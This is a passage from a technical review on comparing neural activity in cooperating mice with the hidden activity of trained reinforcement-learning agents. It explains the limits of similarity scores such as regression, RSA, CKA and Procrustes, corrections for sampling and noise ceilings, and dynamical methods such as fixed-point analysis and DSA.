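In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the necessity argument applies more strongly to the agents than to the mice. The agents' targets moved, so a fixed routine would have failed, but a pair of mice could have relied partly on timing. The task therefore did not guarantee that the mice would use information about each other, and finding that they did was a discovery about the mice.

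### The same behaviour from different activity

Where a network does have to use its partner's position, the task still leaves much of its activity undetermined. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out for linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network turns an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x and then into an output y = W₂h. Take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The new output is

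W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

This is the same as before for every input, although the hidden activity has changed from h to Qh.

A network that has to output p − s, the partner's distance from its target minus the agent's own, could use one hidden unit that carries s and another that carries p, with output weights of −1 and +1. If the first unit's activity were ten times larger and its output weight ten times smaller, the output would stay the same. But if s and p are independent and have equal variance, the partner's share of the variance in hidden activity would fall from 50% to about 1%. A third network could have a single unit that carries p − s, from which no decoder could recover either distance exactly. Two agents could therefore behave identically and differ greatly in the partner's unique variance, which was Jiang and colleagues' main measure of partner representation.

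The same freedom exists in networks with the ReLU units that Jiang and colleagues used. Braun and colleagues trained one to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its connections until its hidden activity for 1,024 images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The altered network still gave each training image the same label as before. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a pattern, but the example shows that correct behaviour alone does little to constrain a network's hidden activity.

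The activity of brains and trained networks does often reflect the structure of their tasks, so something besides the task must be narrowing the possible representations. Braun and colleagues showed that, in linear networks, resistance to noise in the connections is enough to do this, but good performance on new data and resistance to noisy inputs are not. The networks that best tolerate noise in their connections have small hidden activity and output weights overall, and they all have the same geometry. In the example above, an error e in the first output weight shifts the output by e × s in the original network but by 10 × e × s in the rescaled one.

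Biological connections fluctuate, and common training methods tend to favour small weights in artificial networks. A mouse and an agent might therefore develop similar representational geometry because both have efficient solutions. This similarity would be more interesting than one that came only from sharing a task, but it would not be specific to cooperation.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that can perform them are more likely to be alike. It proves that, for common types of artificial unit, including ReLU, minimal networks that solve the same sufficiently hard tasks are equivalent up to a linear mapping. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' result, because their most arbitrary solutions are not minimal. A linear mapping also allows the tenfold rescaling in the example, so the proof doesn't determine how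 strong each variable is. A network of 256 units learning to move around an 8-by-8 grid probably has far more capacity than it needs, so the proof may not apply to it.

### Why one variable dominates another

How strongly a network represents a variable also depends on how it learned that variable. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two independent features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It learned both perfectly. In the layer just before the output, where the two features had equivalent roles, the easy one accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. In Lampinen and colleagues' 2024 experiments, teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap.

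In Jiang and colleagues' study, both the mice and the agents learned to earn rewards individually before they learned to cooperate. If both turned out to represent their own position more strongly than their partner's, this order of learning might be the reason. Lampinen and colleagues also suggest that AI models with different architectures may match brain activity about equally well partly because networks would learn simple features whatever their training objective. Position is one such feature.

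### Which similarities would be surprising?

The table applies these results to findings that a study of cooperating mice and agents might report in both.

| Finding in both mice and agents | Expected from the task? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Activity differs when the partner is ready and when it is far away | Yes, unless a routine is enough | The two situations call for different actions |
| A decoder can read the partner's position | Mostly | In agents it is an input, and even untrained networks pass on their inputs |
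| The partner signal is weaker when the partner can't affect the reward | Mostly | Agents in other tasks also kept less information when it had little use |
| Activity separates the same partner distances, even among those that all call for waiting | No | The agent could treat all of them alike |
| The partner's position and the individual's own have the same relative strength | No | Rescaling changes their strength but not the behaviour |
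| The two distances combine into one quantity, such as p − s | Only partly | The difference is useful, but a network can keep the distances separate until the output |

Most of the findings Jiang and colleagues made in both systems belong in the first two rows. They confirm that the mice and the agents used information about their partners, but they would be likely even if mice and agents worked quite differently inside. A difference could still appear in the third row, because other mice matter to a mouse for many reasons outside the experiment.

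A match in one of the last three rows would be better evidence of shared structure, if learning order and a general preference for economical activity could not explain it. The agents' "hold" units are a possible example of the last row, because their activity increased with p − s. Finding the same combination in individual ACC neurons would be more surprising than finding that both systems represent the partner's position.

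## How can an agent's activity be compared directly with neural recordings?

A direct comparison uses a similarity score, and every such score is calculated from the same two tables. Table X has a row for each condition, such as "near my own port, partner far from its port", and a column for each neuron. Table Y has the same rows and a column for each of the agent's units. For a typical mouse and agent from the study by Jiang and colleagues, X would have about 375 columns and Y would have 256.

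Although the rows of the two tables must match, the columns can't, because a particular neuron in a mouse has no counterpart among the agent's units. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) points out that subtracting one table from the other would make a network look different from itself if its neurons were listed in a different order. Each method therefore allows certain transformations between the two systems and measures the mismatch that remains. The choice of transformations determines which differences between a mouse and an agent the method can detect.

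### Putting mice and agents in the same conditions

In vision research, experimenters can show a monkey and a network the same photographs, but mice choose where to go, so researchers have to find matching conditions afterwards.

One option is to match agent and animal activity by event. The researcher takes the last few seconds before each correct poke, averages over pokes, and treats each slice of time as a condition. *NeuroLens* (2026) uses time slices within a trial this way to compare brain recordings from different days. Similarly, *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a table with 1,080 rows, one for each combination of 72 kinds of trial and 15 slices of 50 milliseconds. However, an agent's steps have no fixed length in seconds, so the last second before a mouse's poke could correspond to one step or to four.

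Matching by position is better suited to questions about a partner. The researcher divides each animal's distance from its port into near and far, or into finer bins, and averages the activity over all the moments that share the same combination of the two animals' distances. The agents' positions on their grid can be combined in the same way. Some combinations will be rare, because partners that coordinate well tend to approach together. A mouse may also behave differently at the same position, grooming on one visit and waiting on the next. Each combination should still count as one row, because if every moment were a row, the score would depend mostly on the common combinations, in which the two distances rise and fall together.

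The researcher could also replay the mice's paths to the trained network. The agents of Jiang and colleagues receive only coordinates, so the researcher could convert both mice's positions to grid squares and feed them to the network step by step. The hidden state would then reflect the same history as the mouse's activity. But an agent would not have chosen many of these moves, and it never trained with a partner that spent seconds touching noses across a divider, so its activity on such stretches might be unlike anything in its own task. To check for this, the researcher could compare the action the network ranks highest at each step with what the mouse did next, and treat stretches where they disagree with caution.

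The choice of conditions also affects the score. Potter and colleagues measured the similarity of their language models using four sets of texts, and the scores from Wikipedia articles and school maths problems agreed relatively poorly. For the mice, a table built mostly from data recorded while they were drinking would be a poor test of partner representation, because the partner signal in the ACC is weaker during drinking.

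### Predicting neurons from units

Linear regression predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the units' activities. The researcher first subtracts each column's average, then finds the table of weights B that gives the smallest error. The score is the share of the neurons' variance that the prediction explains:

R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

Here ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X. With enough units, the fit can be perfect even if the units carry only random noise. For example, with 100 conditions and 256 such units, some set of weights will reproduce any neuron's responses exactly. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that this problem affects every score that is unchanged by invertible linear transformations of the activity. Once a network has as many independent units as there are conditions, such a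 score is the same whatever the network has learned.

The usual remedy is cross-validation, which scores the predictions on conditions left out of the fit. Those conditions need to differ from the ones used in the fit. Neighbouring slices of one approach to the port are almost identical, so leaving out whole trials or whole combinations of positions is safer. Researchers often also use ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

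Without that penalty, the regression score does not depend on how strongly the agent represents a variable, because a large weight can compensate for tiny variation in the units. The score also does not fall when much of the agent's activity has no equivalent in the brain. Predicting the units from the neurons would reveal that activity, and generally gives a different score. Regression from units to neurons is therefore closer to a test of shared information than of shared geometry.

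### Comparing the distances between conditions

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in 2008, avoids having to predict neurons from units. For each system separately, the researcher calculates how far apart the activity patterns are for every pair of conditions:

dᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

where xᵢ is row i of the table. Ten conditions give 45 distances. The score is the correlation between the brain's list of distances and the agent's, usually after replacing the distances with their ranks. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain, the distances capture which distinctions between conditions a system emphasises and which it plays down. Moerel and colleagues' comparison of two people's responses to images followed the same logic, with decoding accuracy as the distance.

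Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related. It works with dot products between activity patterns instead of distances. After the researcher subtracts the column averages, the formula is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron and every unit, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. CKA stays the same if all of an agent's activity doubles, or if a rotation mixes its units while preserving the distances between activity patterns, but it changes if activity stretches more in one direction than in others. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a score should be sensitive to such stretching, because networks trained from different random starting weights still develop similar large principal components.

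Both methods can miss a match between systems that work equally well. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example that we can apply to a partner's direction. Suppose four neurons respond most strongly to a partner in the north, east, south and west respectively, and each responds less as the partner moves away from that direction, stopping at 90°. A partner in each of these four directions then activates a different single neuron, so the dot product between any two of the four activity patterns is 0.

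If all four preferences turn by 45°, a partner to the north activates two neurons, each at 0.71 of full strength, and a partner to the east activates one of the same neurons. The dot product of the north and east patterns rises to 0.5. A linear decoder can recover the direction perfectly from either set of neurons, but RSA and CKA would treat the two sets as different. The two codes are fully equivalent only if the task treats all directions alike, so the difference could matter for a mouse with a port in one particular direction.

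### Rotating one system onto the other

The Procrustes method looks for the rotation, or reflection, that brings the agent's patterns as close as possible to the brain's. If one table has fewer columns, the researcher can add columns of zeros. The distance is an angle:

θ = min over Q of arccos( ⟨X, YQ⟩ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) )

Q is the rotation, and ⟨X, YQ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. An angle of 0° means the patterns have the same shape, whatever their overall size, and 90° means they have nothing in common. Cloos and colleagues convert the angle into a score, 1 − θ/90°, where 1 is a perfect match.

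Williams and colleagues placed this method in a family of "shape distances" that behave like ordinary distances. If an agent is 20° from each of two mice, for example, the mice can't be more than 40° apart. This limit helps when grouping many animals and agents by similarity, but other scores don't guarantee it. When Williams and colleagues used a standard form of RSA to compare 48 regions of the mouse brain, 14 of the 1,128 pairs were farther apart than their distances to a third region should allow.

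The family also includes stricter and looser distances, ranging from one that pairs neurons and units one to one to one that allows any invertible linear transformation. Looser distances need data from more conditions, because a more flexible alignment can fit chance patterns in the sample. In a test on image-recognition networks, one of the more flexible distances was still changing after 10,000 images.

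RSA, CKA, Procrustes and regression do not test dynamics, because their scores would stay the same if the rows of both tables were reordered in the same way. For regression, this is true only if the same conditions are held out of the fit.

### A near-perfect score without a partner representation

A small example shows how much the choice of score matters for cooperation. In its four conditions, an individual is either near its own port (s = 1) or far from it (s = −1), and its partner is either near the partner's port (p = 1) or far from it (p = −1). The individual's brain has two neurons, with activities s and 0.3p, so it represents its partner more weakly than itself. A "self-only" agent has one unit, with activity s, and no information about its partner.

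Across the four conditions, s × s adds up to 4 and s × p adds up to 0. YᵀX therefore has the entries 4 and 0, YᵀY is 4, and XᵀX has 4 and 0.36 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This gives

CKA = 4² / (4 × √(4² + 0.36²)) = 1/√1.0081 ≈ 0.996

Regression predicts the first neuron perfectly and the second not at all, so it explains 4 of the 4.36 units of variance, or about 92%. This would look like an excellent match, even though the agent could not do the task because it cannot determine when to wait.

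Now consider a "balanced" agent with two units, s and p, which represents its partner as strongly as itself.

| Score | Self-only agent | Balanced agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regression from units to neurons | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| RSA, using ranks | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | 0.996 | 0.77 |
| Procrustes, 1 − θ/90° | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The balanced agent, which represents its partner, scores higher than the self-only agent only under regression. It scores lower under CKA and Procrustes because its partner signal is too strong relative to the brain's, and the two agents tie under RSA. These calculations are correct, since the self-only agent's overall geometry is closer to the brain's, but they don't measure whether the agent represents its partner as the brain does.

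Removing own position first distinguishes the two agents. The researcher subtracts from each neuron's or unit's activity its average over the conditions with the same value of s. This leaves 0.3p in the brain, p in the balanced agent, and nothing in the self-only agent. Regression now predicts 100% of the remaining brain activity from the balanced agent's activity and 0% from the self-only agent's. The other three scores are perfect for the balanced agent and undefined for the self-only agent, which has no variation left to compare.

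With real data, the subtraction would leave a little noise rather than nothing, and scores that rescale both tables to the same size would magnify that noise. The researcher should therefore also report how much variance remains. The remainder would include activity that depends on a combination of the two positions, such as that of a neuron that is active only when the mouse is at its port and the partner is away.

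The subtraction works cleanly here because s and p are uncorrelated across the four conditions. If they were correlated, the subtraction would also remove activity that either position could explain. Posture could still account for some of the remaining activity, as it could with unique variance.

### How noise can earn a high score

CKA is so insensitive to the partner in this example because it squares variances. In the brain, the partner's position accounts for 9% as much variance as the animal's own position, but squaring reduces that to 0.81%. Cloos and colleagues derived that, for recordings in general, replacing one component of the activity with noise of equal size lowers CKA roughly in proportion to the square of that component's variance. The Procrustes method is more sensitive to small components.

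To find out what a high similarity score guarantees, researchers started with a table of random numbers and repeatedly adjusted it to make it more similar to real recordings from monkeys. As they adjusted it, they tested whether a decoder could read the task's variables from the table. In one experiment, monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The table reached a CKA similarity score close to 1 with recordings from the frontal eye field, a region involved in eye movements. But a decoder identified which feature the monkey should attend to much less accurately from the table than from the neurons. Scores from unregularised regression without cross-validation had the same problem, as did scores from cross-validated ridge regression at some penalty strengths.

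No single threshold for a good score applied to all the recordings. For one set, a Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough for the table to carry most of the task information, while another set required more than 0.8. Different methods also disagreed about which of several trained recurrent networks was most like the brain. However, on the recordings where Cloos and colleagues tested this, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

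They recommend running the same procedure on one's own data before interpreting a score. With the mouse recordings, a researcher would gradually adjust random numbers to resemble the ACC activity and note the score at which the partner's position can be decoded from them. If the adjusted numbers can reach a CKA of 0.95 without encoding the partner's position, a trained agent's score of 0.95 is no evidence that it represents its partner as the mouse does.

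Trained networks can produce misleading similarity scores even when no one has optimised them for similarity. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks with different training. In their networks, an easy feature accounted for far more of the variance than a hard one. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

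If an agent's own position is the easy feature, an agent trained only for its own reward could look as similar to a cooperating mouse as a cooperative agent does. The comparison therefore needs non-cooperative agents as a baseline. A cooperative agent should match the mouse better than they do, particularly after the researcher removes the effect of each agent's own position.

Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a better formula alone would solve the problem. They found similar biases with cosine similarity, which depends less obviously on variance. Giving every direction of activity equal weight would create a different bias, because many directions are only noise. Interventions provide stronger evidence, but researchers usually use the same biased analyses to choose what to alter. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and then looking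 for the activity behind each part of it. This is easier for a cooperation task than for most of what a brain does, because the experimenter knows that the partner's distance should matter.

### Too few conditions, too few neurons

Small samples distort similarity scores in two opposite ways. With few conditions, unrelated systems look alike. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found that the standard CKA calculation gives high scores to pairs of random tables when neurons outnumber conditions. Shuffling real neural data hardly changed its score either. For two tables of independent random numbers, with m conditions, n₁ neurons and n₂ units, the expected score is approximately

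1 / √((1 + m/n₁)(1 + m/n₂))

Two unrelated tables of random numbers, one for 375 neurons and one for 256 units, have a CKA of about 0.86 with 50 conditions and 0.24 with 1,000. Real neurons are less independent than random numbers, so the baseline for real data would usually be lower, but not zero. A corrected version of CKA averages zero for unrelated tables.

With few neurons, even this corrected version makes similar systems look different. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that recording n of a brain area's many neurons multiplies the expected score by approximately

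1 / √(1 + (γ − 1)/n)

where γ is the effective number of independent directions in which the area's activity varies. The agent needs no such factor, because a researcher can record all its units. If the ACC's activity had 51 effective directions, a perfect match would score about 0.94 with 375 neurons but only 0.71 with 50. A difference between two mice, or two brain regions, could therefore come entirely from how many neurons the microscope captured.

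Chun and colleagues developed an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling. They tested it on monkey recordings by splitting the electrodes in one brain region into two groups, which should match perfectly, with a score of 1. The older estimates fell well short of 1, while the new one came close even with few electrodes. Knowing how many neurons are enough requires an estimate of γ, which small samples also bias. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) proposed a correction for this bias in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* and applied it to calcium imaging and other recordings.

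Another safeguard works with any score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffle the rows of one table so that its conditions no longer match the other's, recalculate the score many times, and set a threshold that few of the shuffled scores exceed. They count any score below the threshold as zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect match is still 1. When they used this method to test the claim that large AI models are converging on the same representations, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, although the models still tended to agree about which items were close neighbours.

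They also showed that reporting the best match among many layers inflates the score. Jiang and colleagues' agents have only one recurrent layer, but picking the best of several time lags, brain regions or stages of training would also inflate it. Repeating the whole search on every shuffle corrects for this.

Two changes would make this test more useful for mice. The first is to shuffle whole trials or shift one recording in time, because shuffling individual rows assumes that they are interchangeable, and neighbouring time slices are not. The second is to shuffle only among conditions with the same own position, which would test whether the two systems share information about the partner. An ordinary shuffle also destroys the match in own position, so a score above the threshold shows only that the systems share something. In the worked example, the self-only agent's CKA would stay at 0.996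 in every such restricted shuffle, which would show that its high score did not depend on the partner.

### How high could a score go?

Even a perfect model of the ACC would not score 1, because recordings contain noise that no model can predict. The noise ceiling is the score that a perfect model would get. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, define it for a regression model as the correlation between a neuron's noise-free signal and its recorded activity. If the researcher averages over n repeats of each condition, the ceiling is

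√(S / (S + N/n))

where S is the variance of the signal and N is the variance of the noise in a single repeat. With S = 1, N = 4 and 10 repeats, the ceiling is 0.85. A model whose predictions correlate with the recording at 0.6 has then reached about 71% of the possible score.

Since S and N are unknown, researchers estimate the ceiling from how consistent the recording is across repeats. They split the repeats into two halves, average each half, and correlate the averages. If that correlation is r, the estimated ceiling is √(2r/(1 + r)), which corrects for each half having only half the repeats. In the example, r would be about 0.56, which again gives 0.85.

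Freely moving mice never repeat a condition exactly. If a mouse arrives at the same position in a different posture, its activity may differ for reasons that a more detailed model could predict, but the calculation treats the difference as noise and sets the ceiling too low. Noise shared between repeats sets the ceiling too high. For example, slow drift in the brightness of a calcium recording could make neighbouring repeats agree and be mistaken for signal. Maier and colleagues tested their results on brain scans and scalp recordings from people, so the accuracy of those results for calcium imaging is unknown.

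Maier and colleagues showed that treating different animals as repeats also makes the common estimators set the ceiling too low, because individuals express the same underlying signals in different mixtures. This may explain why some published models score above their supposed ceiling. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the raw score divided by that bound, capped at 1. For example, a raw score of 0.4 and a lower bound of 0.5 would give a range from 0.4 to 0.8.

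RSA also has a noise ceiling. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) describes an upper bound, based on the set of distances that best fits all the subjects, and a lower bound, based on how well distances fitted to the other subjects predict the one left out. The upper bound can be well above zero even when there is nothing to explain. In *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), the upper bound averaged 0.128 before participants had seen any image, because each participant's own noise was part of the group average, while the lower bound was 0.000.

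An agent's score can also be judged against the similarity between two animals. Using their corrected CKA, Chun and colleagues found that two monkeys scored about 0.6 for V1, an early visual area, 0.45 for V4, and 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex, a later one. Image-recognition networks' scores were also lower for the later area, by a similar proportion. For cooperating mice, an agent's score of 0.3 would be impressive if two mice scored 0.35 with each other, but not if they scored 0.9.

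Researchers can also estimate the signals that several individuals share and compare a model with those signals. *Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment* (2025) did this for eight people listening to the same podcast. The correlation between a language model's predictions and the listeners' brain activity rose from 0.188 to 0.257.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that two individuals can compute the same feature in ways that don't predict each other linearly. A model could therefore match an animal as well as another animal does and still lack that feature. For example, if each mouse represented its partner in its own way but all mice represented their own position alike, an agent that represented only itself could reach the between-mouse benchmark.

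The researcher therefore needs to recalculate the ceiling after removing the effect of the mouse's own position. Suppose the mouse's own position contributes a variance of 1 to a neuron's activity, its partner's position contributes 0.09, and the noise in a single visit has a variance of 1. With 20 visits to each combination of positions, the ceiling is about 0.98 for the neuron's whole activity but only about 0.80 for the part that depends on the partner. With 5 visits, the ceiling for that part would be 0.56. A weak match in that part could mean that the agent represents its partner differently, or only that the mouse did not visit each combination often enough.

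## How can the way activity changes over time be compared?

Geometric scores such as RSA and CKA ignore the order in which activity patterns occur. But a mouse or agent waits from the moment it reaches its port until its partner arrives, and two networks could follow different rules for how their activity changes during that time.

### Two ways to wait

Jiang and colleagues found activity related to holding and proceeding in both mice and agents, but did not establish what sustains a hold. A network could latch, settling into a stable "wait" state until the partner's arrival pushes it out, or it could recompute whether to hold or proceed at every step from the partner's current position.

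An invented one-unit network can illustrate both. The agent waits when the unit's activity h is negative and pokes when it is positive. The input x is −1 when the partner is away, +1 when the partner is ready, and 0 when the partner is out of sight.

Recomputing: hₜ = 0.2 hₜ₋₁ + 0.8 xₜ

Latching: hₜ = tanh(2 hₜ₋₁ + 3 xₜ)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

| Network | Activity while the partner is away | Next two steps if the partner becomes ready | Next three steps if the partner is hidden instead |
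|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | −1.00 | 0.60, 0.92 | −0.20, −0.04, −0.01 |
| Latching | −1.00 | 0.76, 1.00 | −0.96, −0.96, −0.96 |

While the partner is visible, the two networks have similar activity and make the same choices. When the partner disappears, the recomputing network loses its decision almost at once, but the latching network keeps waiting.

When Jiang and colleagues removed the partner's position from their trained agents' input, coordination collapsed. This would happen under either mechanism, because even a latching agent needs input to detect the partner's arrival. Hiding the partner for only a few steps, while it is still far away, would better distinguish the two. The agents normally receive their partner's position at every step, so they have little need to latch. A mouse that turns away to groom might benefit more from latching.

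If a mouse relied partly on timing, its neural activity could instead move steadily along a path during the wait, like the hand of a clock. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review, describes several ways neural activity can keep time, including repeating cycles and paths followed at different speeds.

### Finding where a network comes to rest

Fixed-point analysis can distinguish latching from recomputing in an agent, because the researcher knows the rule F that turns the agent's previous activity and current input into its new activity. The researcher holds the input constant at some value x and looks for fixed points, which are states h* that the rule leaves unchanged:

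h* = F(h*, x)

A computer starts from many hidden states that the network visited during the task and adjusts each one to make q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖² as small as possible. The state is a fixed point if q reaches zero, and a slow point, where activity barely changes over the length of the task, if q is tiny but above zero.

The next step is to find out what happens after a small disturbance. Near a fixed point,

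hₜ − h* ≈ J (hₜ₋₁ − h*)

where J, the Jacobian, lists how much each unit's next activity changes with each unit's present activity. The eigenvalues of J give the factors by which disturbances in particular directions grow or shrink at each step. Disturbances fade if the factor's size is below 1, grow if it is above 1, and persist if it is close to 1. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites a theorem that justifies this approximation near most fixed points, though not where a disturbance neither grows nor fades.

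With the partner hidden (x = 0), the latching network has stable fixed points at −0.96 and 0.96, where a disturbance shrinks to about 17% of its size at each step. It also has an unstable fixed point at 0, where disturbances double at each step. The recomputing network has one fixed point, at 0, where disturbances shrink to 20% at each step. Disturbances shrink at almost the same rate near the stable points of both networks, so the number of stable states is what distinguishes the networks.

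The choice of input matters because each network has only one fixed point when x = −1. The real agents always receive coordinates for their partner, so a researcher would look for a partner position at which a waiting state and a poking state are both stable.

Some networks have a line of fixed points, which can store a running total. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) found such a line in networks trained to classify the sentiment of reviews. Shi and colleagues' marmoset model would need something similar, because its evidence about the partner has to stay constant while the animal looks away.

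This analysis is much harder in a mouse because nobody knows the rule its neurons follow. Ostrow and colleagues also point out that testing for fixed points requires disturbances that experimenters may be unable to produce.

### What trained networks have in common

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested how much fixed points vary between networks that solve the same task. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, with 30 random starting points for each combination.

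In one task, the network had to remember whether the last pulse on each of three channels was +1 or −1. A typical network stored the eight possible combinations as stable fixed points at the corners of a cube, with unstable points in between. To map the connections between these points, the researchers started each network slightly away from each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it went. The maps were very similar across architectures.

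The geometry of the activity varied much more, and networks clustered by architecture and activation function. On another task, adding up a noisy signal, a geometric score could be higher between trained and untrained networks than between two trained networks with different activation functions. All the architectures solved that task with an approximate line of fixed points, but the arrangement of the points depended somewhat on the activation function, and some architectures spread the running total over more directions of activity. The comparison requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers left out the few memory networks with an unusual number.

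Fixed points are therefore a better basis than geometry for comparing systems built as differently as a mouse and an agent. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues argue that if a property appears in every architecture, the task probably determines it, and we should expect it in brains too. Their memory task requires the network to store pulses because they vanish. In the cooperation task, the partner's position is available throughout, so the task doesn't determine whether a network latches or recomputes. Finding the same mechanism in mice and agents would therefore be informative.

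The training method matters too, so *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, is too general in concluding that networks trained on the same task converge on equivalent dynamics. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained networks of one type to judge one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. Some networks learned from rewards and others from the correct answers, and both methods could produce high accuracy.

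During a long stimulus, the networks trained on correct answers nearly always settled into a fixed point. Those trained on rewards often settled into a lasting rhythm, especially when the signal was ambiguous, but they still stored their final decisions as fixed points. The reward-trained networks used ReLU units and proximal policy optimisation, as the cooperating agents did, so a cooperating agent might also settle into a rhythm while it waits. A search for fixed points alone would miss that rhythm.

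### Comparing rules from recordings alone

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced, needs only recordings, so it can be used on a brain as well as a network. It has four steps:

1. Record activity from both systems at regular intervals.
2. Join the activity at each moment to the activity at several earlier moments. This is delay embedding.
3. Reduce the result to a limited number of components, v, and find the matrix A that best predicts the next moment from the present one: vₜ₊₁ ≈ A vₜ.
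4. Find the rotation or reflection C that makes the two systems' matrices as similar as possible. The distance is the mismatch that remains:

d = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

Suppose a neuron's activity cycles through 0, 1, 0, −1. After a 0, the next value could be 1 or −1, so the present value alone isn't enough to predict it. If we also include the previous value, which is called delay embedding, a linear rule is enough: xₜ₊₁ = −xₜ₋₁. Each step rotates the pair of values (present, previous) by 90° around a circle. Delay embedding also helps when the microscope misses most of a region's neurons, because the past activity of the recorded neurons contains information about the others.

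In step 4, C⁻¹ translates a state of the first system into the second system's coordinates, A₂ moves it forward in time, and C translates it back. If the second system goes around the same circle at half the speed, its matrix turns states by 45°, and no choice of C brings the distance below about 1.08. A mirror image of the first system would be at a distance of 0 from it.

Ostrow and colleagues applied DSA to 240 networks trained on the three-channel memory task. The DSA distances between the networks were close to zero, and a classifier could barely use them to identify a network's architecture, although it could do so easily with Procrustes distances. DSA also distinguished almost perfectly between the team's three kinds of network with matching average trajectories, because noise pushed individual trials off the average path and the way activity recovered depended on the rule. A comparison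 of mice and agents should therefore keep trials separate rather than average them as researchers often do for geometric scores.

The distance also depends on how the researcher matches an agent's steps to seconds. Suppose disturbances in an agent shrink to 90% of their size at each step, and so to about 66% over four steps. If each fitted matrix were a single number, the distance between the agent and a copy of itself sampled every fourth step would be 0.24. But the one-step and four-step rules are topologically conjugate, since raising each state to the fourth power, while keeping its sign, translates the first rule into the second. Whether they count as the same computation depends on the research question. For example, the difference in speed matters if the task has a time limit.

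In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) prove that this problem is general. DSA distance can be large between conjugate systems and small between non-conjugate ones, because the best C need not correspond to any real translation between states. Their alternative considers only alignments that such a translation could produce. With it, they identified disguised copies of simple systems that DSA missed, but they had supplied a set of candidate translations that included the correct one, and nobody has such a set for a mouse and an agent.

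### When activity follows its input

Standard DSA also leaves out input, which could make a recomputing network look as if it latches. In the one-unit example, suppose the partner is away half the time and ready half the time, and its state stays the same from one step to the next 95% of the time. The recomputing network's activity will change slowly because its input does. A linear fit that leaves out the input would estimate that 93% of the activity carries over at each step, although the network itself retains only 20%. Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi warn against this kind of mistake in neural recordings in *Modeling and dissociation of intrinsic and input-driven neural population dynamics underlying behavior* (2024).

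Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, extended the method by adding the input u to the fitted rule:

vₜ₊₁ ≈ A vₜ + B uₜ

In the example, this would recover the true values of 0.2 and 0.8. InputDSA then compares the two systems' A matrices, which describe how activity sustains itself, separately from their B matrices, which describe how it responds to input. The fitting procedure also allows for input that reaches the recorded neurons late because it passes through unrecorded ones first. In simulations that recorded only 2 of 20 variables, InputDSA with this procedure grouped systems by their response to input with a score of 0.83, where 1 is best, compared with 0.19 for a simpler procedure.

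Huang and colleagues used InputDSA to analyse neural activity in rats that heard clicks on both sides and had to turn towards the side with more. After the estimated moment at which a rat committed to a choice, the activity depended less on the clicks and more on its own previous state. A measure of how easily input could steer the activity fell by a median of 48%. Neural activity in a waiting mouse might likewise respond to the mouse's partner at first and then settle into a self-sustaining state.

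The researcher knows an agent's input exactly, but for a mouse would have to use the partner's tracked position as a substitute for what the mouse sees, hears and smells. In tests on networks trained to make reaching movements, Huang and colleagues found that comparisons of A were reliable even with poor substitutes for the input, while comparisons of B needed substitutes that resembled the real input. The method also assumes that input simply adds to activity. That may not hold for cooperation, where a partner's poke raised an agent's value estimate only when the agent was close to its own target.

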